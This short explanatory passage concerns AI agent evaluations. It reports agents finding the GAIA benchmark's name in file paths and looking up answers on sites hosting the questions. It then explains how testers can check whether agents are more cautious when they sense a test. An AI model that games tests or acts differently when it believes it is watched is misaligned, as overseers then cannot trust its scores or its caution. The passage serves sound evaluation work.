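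Agents can easily find signs that they are being tested. Researchers at Princeton found that the file paths in their GAIA tests contained the benchmark's name. In many cases, agents also went straight to websites that host copies of the questions and looked up the answers. The researchers removed the name from the paths and blocked the common sites. They did not report whether the name changed how the agents behaved, but looking up answers would have raised the accuracy scores.

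A tester can measure the effect with one more matched pair: the same task with and without an obvious sign of a test, such as a folder called "benchmark". If the agent checks more often when the sign is there, its other test results probably overstate its caution. If it checks equally often, that is only weak reassurance, because the agent may have recognised both as tests. Reading the agent's reasoning for mentions of a test can help, but an agent may suspect a test without writing it down.

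Records of live use, where mistakes matter, are a better comparison. A company can count how often its agent checks before permanent actions in those records and compare that rate with the test. If the agent checks before 90% of permanent deletions in the test but only 60% in live use, the company should plan on 60% unless it finds a difference between the tasks that explains the gap.
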